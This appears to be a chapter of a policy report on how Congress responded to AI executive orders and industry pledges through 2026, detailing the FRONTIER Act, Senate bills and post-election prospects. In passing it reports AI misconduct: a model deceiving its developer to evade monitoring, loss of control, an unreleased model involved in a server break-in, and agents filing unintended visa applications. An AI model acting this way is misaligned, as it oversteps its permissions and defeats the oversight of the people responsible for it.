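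None of the AI polls described here held the policy fixed and changed only the instrument. Doing so would be simple. A pollster could describe one rule, that an outside auditor must check every frontier model, and tell a random half of the sample that Congress had passed it and the other half that the president had ordered it. A third group could read that companies had promised it. To compare any two groups of 500 people, when opinion is evenly divided, the margin of error on the difference between them is

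1.96 × √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500) ≈ 0.062,

or about six percentage points. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people could therefore detect a large dislike of executive orders but would miss a small one. Narrowing the margin to three points would take more than 2,000 people in each group. That would cost more than most news organisations spend on a single question, but little compared with what companies and campaign groups now spend on AI politics.

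## How legislators responded

An executive announcement could speed up a law by giving legislators something to copy, replace it by making it seem unnecessary, or make no difference. Congress is a good test case because its members have been writing AI bills since 2023, while presidents issued pledges and orders on the same subject. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general AI safety law.

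### The bridge that led nowhere

The White House called the commitments of July 2023 a bridge to government action and said it would pursue bipartisan legislation. After Biden's order that October, his administration asked lawmakers to develop their own policies. A bipartisan group formed by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, published a report in 2024 that recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and build safeguards around it. There was "little follow up", according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026).

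Congress was slow to legislate on other technology too, so the pledges may not explain its delay on AI. A bipartisan bill on children's safety online also stalled repeatedly, although the White House had no comparable accord with companies that could have made that bill look unnecessary. In 2023 AI had not caused the kind of shock that, according to Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, moves Congress to act. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," he told AP.

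### An order and a draft in the same week

Trump signed his order on testing models on 2 June 2026. Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. At 269 pages, the draft was too long to have been written in response to the order. According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, it was probably no coincidence that the draft followed the Illinois legislature's vote for yearly audits.

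Obernolte and Trahan did take one thing from the executive branch, the government's testing centre, CAISI. Their draft would have written it into law and authorised $100 million a year for it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times its current funding.

Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that AI companies hoped Trump's order would strengthen their case for a federal law, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman was visiting members of Congress the next day. The companies wanted relief from state laws, which the order had not given them. But Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said that before the order "we were willing to talk". Many Democrats preferred to wait until after the election, when they might have more control over the result.

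The most disputed part of the draft would have stopped states from regulating how developers build models. This override would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it. Two technology trade groups supported the draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, criticised the override (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The leaders of a House commission on AI, including the California Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

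Obernolte and Trahan divided up the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. The part on frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with two other Republicans and three Democrats, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and a company's duties grow with its size. This table is based on the bill's text. The money figures include affiliates and cover the previous three years, and each group also has the duties of the groups above it.

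| Developer | Who counts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the line | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework and follow it; register with the Commerce Department; hire an auditor every year |
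| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the safeguards are good enough |

A company with $2 billion in revenue and $8 billion in spending would therefore need an auditor but not a licensed assessor. A new under secretary of commerce would run the scheme and could raise these thresholds but not lower them. That restriction is strange because developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computing power, so a model just below the threshold in 2029 could be more dangerous than one above it today.

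The yearly audit checks whether the company followed its own framework, as in Illinois, while the licensed assessment determines whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company can't make payment depend on the audit's result.

Suppose an assessor finds that a developer would not notice one of its models breaking into another company's servers. The bill sets out what happens next:

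1. The assessor sends its report to the company and the under secretary at the same time. It must report at least every six months.
2. Within 14 days the company explains in writing how it will fix the problem.
3. Within another seven days the assessor gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of getting the report, the company sends the under secretary the main findings and the assessor's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

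If the assessor thinks the danger is imminent and catastrophic, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The weakest part of this is the definition of adequate. The safeguards have to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion. The expected loss is

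0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million,

and a popular model could easily bring its users more than that. Most people would not accept a one in 1,000 chance of such a disaster from a single product, but an assessor who applied the definition literally might have to. The under secretary could set stricter minimum requirements for frameworks, but the definition would still govern the assessment.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

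Developers would have to report a critical safety incident to the under secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. These incidents include theft of model weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. If someone might die or suffer serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. The reporting requirements also cover models that a company uses only internally, so they could have applied to the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Developers would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for most violations.

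### Stopping a model, and stopping the states

The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

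The bill's process would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause seems to be a response to the export controls that Lutnick placed on Anthropic's models in June, but it might not have prevented them, because his stated reason was that foreign military intelligence could obtain the models. A future secretary could avoid the bill's hearings by giving the same reason.

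In exchange, companies would get one set of rules. States could not enforce laws that put new obligations on developers for disclosure, outside audits or incident reports related to catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States could still protect children, regulate the businesses that use AI, and enforce general laws. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the federal reports and sue developers for penalties.

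The June draft's override would have expired after three years, along with its audit and transparency rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The introduced bill's override would last until Congress repealed it. It also appears to take effect immediately, while developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. During that year, California might be unable to enforce its own framework requirement, and the federal one would not yet apply.

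### The bill beside the accord

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act almost ten weeks before Trump and the six companies signed the accord. This table compares the accord with the bill on the accord's four layers, then on some things the accord lacks.

| The 2026 accord | The FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | A public framework with danger thresholds, tests of each frontier model against them, and a process for deciding on release and internal use |
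| An internal team that checks the controls | "Internal governance practices", with an auditor to check whether senior staff have real authority |
| An independent external auditor, with no definition of independence and no publication | A yearly audit with rules on independence; a licensed assessor for the largest companies; redacted reports in public |
| An independent committee of the board | No equivalent |
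| No duty to report incidents | Reports within 72 hours |
| No outside power to stop a model | Emergency orders from the Commerce Secretary |
| No penalties | Fines, and prison for defying an emergency order |

The bill is much stronger on the third layer. A consultancy that owned shares in a developer could audit that developer under the accord but not under the bill. A company that hires a properly independent auditor by the December deadline will have done some of what the bill would require.

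The accord is broader than the bill on the first layer, because its controls are supposed to stop models from entering any technical system in unintended ways, while the bill's frameworks deal only with catastrophic risks. When Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. The bill would have required Anthropic to report the episode only if it counted as loss of control, a term the bill doesn't define.

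The board committee is the only layer the bill leaves out entirely. Legislators could add one without much trouble, since American law already requires listed companies to have independent audit committees.

### The objection on the day of the signing

On 29 September, while the companies' leaders were in Washington, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected.

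The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set and enforce technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, 50% longer than the voluntary review under Trump's June order. They would also have had to write safety plans and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Brian Schatz of Hawaii co-sponsored the bill, and Andy Kim of New Jersey, another Democrat, spoke in favour of it.

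Warner said the bill was "as pared down as possible", but it did not yet have a number or a hearing. He almost certainly did not expect all 100 senators to accept it. The request was mainly a way to make a Republican object in public on the day of the White House lunch.

Cruz said the bill would give the board and the department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said that a federal law had to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and that Congress should not legislate hastily or without both parties. He presented AI as an economic and ideological race with China.

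The point about judges had a basis in a different bill that Cruz was negotiating with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described a version that would let the Commerce Secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. It was not clear what would count as reasonable. The negotiators were also discussing a role for the federal courts in blocking unsafe models, and an override of some state laws.

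But on the morning of the objection, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election. Trump had also said on 14 September that existing law gave him the tools he needed, which suggested that he would not sign one. Cruz was therefore asking Warner to wait for a bill that had no date and was unlikely to become law under Trump.

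Republicans also blocked one another. On 16 September John Kennedy of Louisiana tried the same procedure for a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI models, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Paul wondered whether doctors would have to build one into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study could cause more delay.

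### What members made of the accord

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, attended the lunch. Afterwards he said Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel on this" and praised what he called the industry's "statement of principles", but did not commit to any bill. The day before, he had said that "we do not need a moratorium" because America would lose the race to China, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*.

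Other Republicans disagreed with him to different degrees. Thom Tillis of North Carolina thought the meeting could lead companies to work out "self-imposed regs" and some form of certification. Josh Hawley of Missouri published an article that same day calling for mandatory tests before release. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had already introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would have had the Energy Department run a testing programme.

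Schatz asked whether anyone trusted companies to regulate themselves just before "the biggest IPOs in human history", meaning their first sales of shares to the public. This is a good question about the accord, because a company about to go public has strong reasons both to appear careful and to avoid delaying a product. Schumer had said the meeting would be "an utter failure" without real guardrails.

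The next day, Senate Democrats acted on that argument by blocking a Republican bill to protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* reports that all but four of them opposed it. The vote was 57 to 43 in favour, short of the 60 votes the bill needed, although the House had passed it by 417 to 3. The bill only required state regulators to consider new standards, and Schumer said that optional rules amounted to "zero". Democrats also had a reason to deny Republicans a success, because an election was five weeks away.

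Some House Democrats wanted to go well beyond both the FRONTIER Act and the accord, which relies on the companies' own controls. Ro Khanna of California co-sponsored a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to ban AI superintelligence, in the older sense of AI that outperforms people. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Khanna also planned a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place, with criminal penalties for employees who disabled technical safeguards.

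Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a narrower bill that would require developers to keep the technical means to shut their systems down. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

Obernolte and Trahan kept working on the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte argued that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In mid-September he hoped for a committee hearing in November. Saxena reported that 107 House Democrats asked Johnson that week to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards.

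### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. From January they will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They would need four Republican votes to get most bills through the Senate, and 11 in the Senate and about 31 in the House to override a veto by Trump. A mild bill might get that many votes, but a ban on superintelligence almost certainly would not.

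Three days after the signing, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House.

The larger majority has also changed what Trahan is willing to accept. She is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Massachusetts could then require evaluations every four months, as its Senate bill proposes, even though the federal assessor might report only every six. Her version would also require more incident reporting, and add disclosure and audits where AI helps to build new models.

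The revised version is better for safety than the July bill, and it answers the objection that Congress would be weakening existing protection. But it leaves out most of what the industry and Republicans wanted from a federal law. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She could probably pass her version in the House with Democratic votes alone, but it would face a Republican minority in the Senate and a president who wants to override state laws.

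Democrats also disagree about who should write the rules. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, would not rule out a special House committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland backed a joint committee, but on 1 December he lost the contest for party leader to Schumer, who has not taken a position.

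The argument is partly about status, but a single committee could also hear all the evidence on frontier models and consider a bill without splitting it. However, select committees often can't send bills to the floor, and a panel without that power could only recommend a text to the committees it was meant to replace. The new committee would also take months to set up and staff.

In November, members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which they could do without anyone's approval. George Whitesides and Don Beyer lead it for the Democrats and Moran for the Republicans. They plan to help write bills and to gather information quickly when an AI system malfunctions. A caucus has no formal powers, but its members can take its ideas to committees that do.

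The AI measures that advanced before the end of the year dealt with construction and chip sales, and neither would require developers to test their models. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bipartisan bill that would change federal construction permits and protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. Members of both parties also wanted the annual defence bill to limit sales of advanced chips to China, an idea that Johnson and Jeffries both supported.

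### A reason to wait, or a first draft

Critics of voluntary pledges fear that an accord gives opponents of a law a reason to delay it. The best evidence for this is that Johnson answered questions about legislation by pointing to the companies' principles. The accord's mild line about codifying its steps "over time" supports his position.

However, Johnson had already said on 13 September that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and the Senate talks had stalled before the lunch. None of Cruz's reasons, as Roll Call reported them, depended on the accord. The accord probably made refusing easier to explain and changed few positions.

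Trump's opposition mattered more than the accord. Johnson largely deferred to the White House on AI, and few Republicans want to fight their own president over a bill he seems unlikely to sign. Trump made his view clear in posts and remarks two weeks before the signing, and he could have held up a law without any accord. Biden, by contrast, asked for legislation and did not get it.

The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois audit bill both came before the 2026 accord, so its timing doesn't support the opposite argument, that accords serve as drafts for later laws. The companies may even have borrowed from the two measures.

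The argument works better for older announcements. The safety frameworks that companies promised at Seoul and the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order both went into California's law, and Obernolte and Trahan then put them in a federal bill. These ideas reached Congress mostly through the states, and state laws also gave companies a reason to want a federal law. Executive announcements gave legislators provisions to use in a bill, but did not secure the votes to pass it.

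In March 2026, Schatz and five other Democratic senators introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to stop Trump's order against state AI laws from taking effect, as Maui Now reported in *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026). To become law, the bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

Congress can investigate without Trump's signature. Democrats plan to look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and from January their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. The accord sends auditors' findings only to each company's board, but a House committee could demand to see them. If the audits turn out to be superficial, legislators could cite them as evidence for a mandatory version, which they could not have done without the accord.
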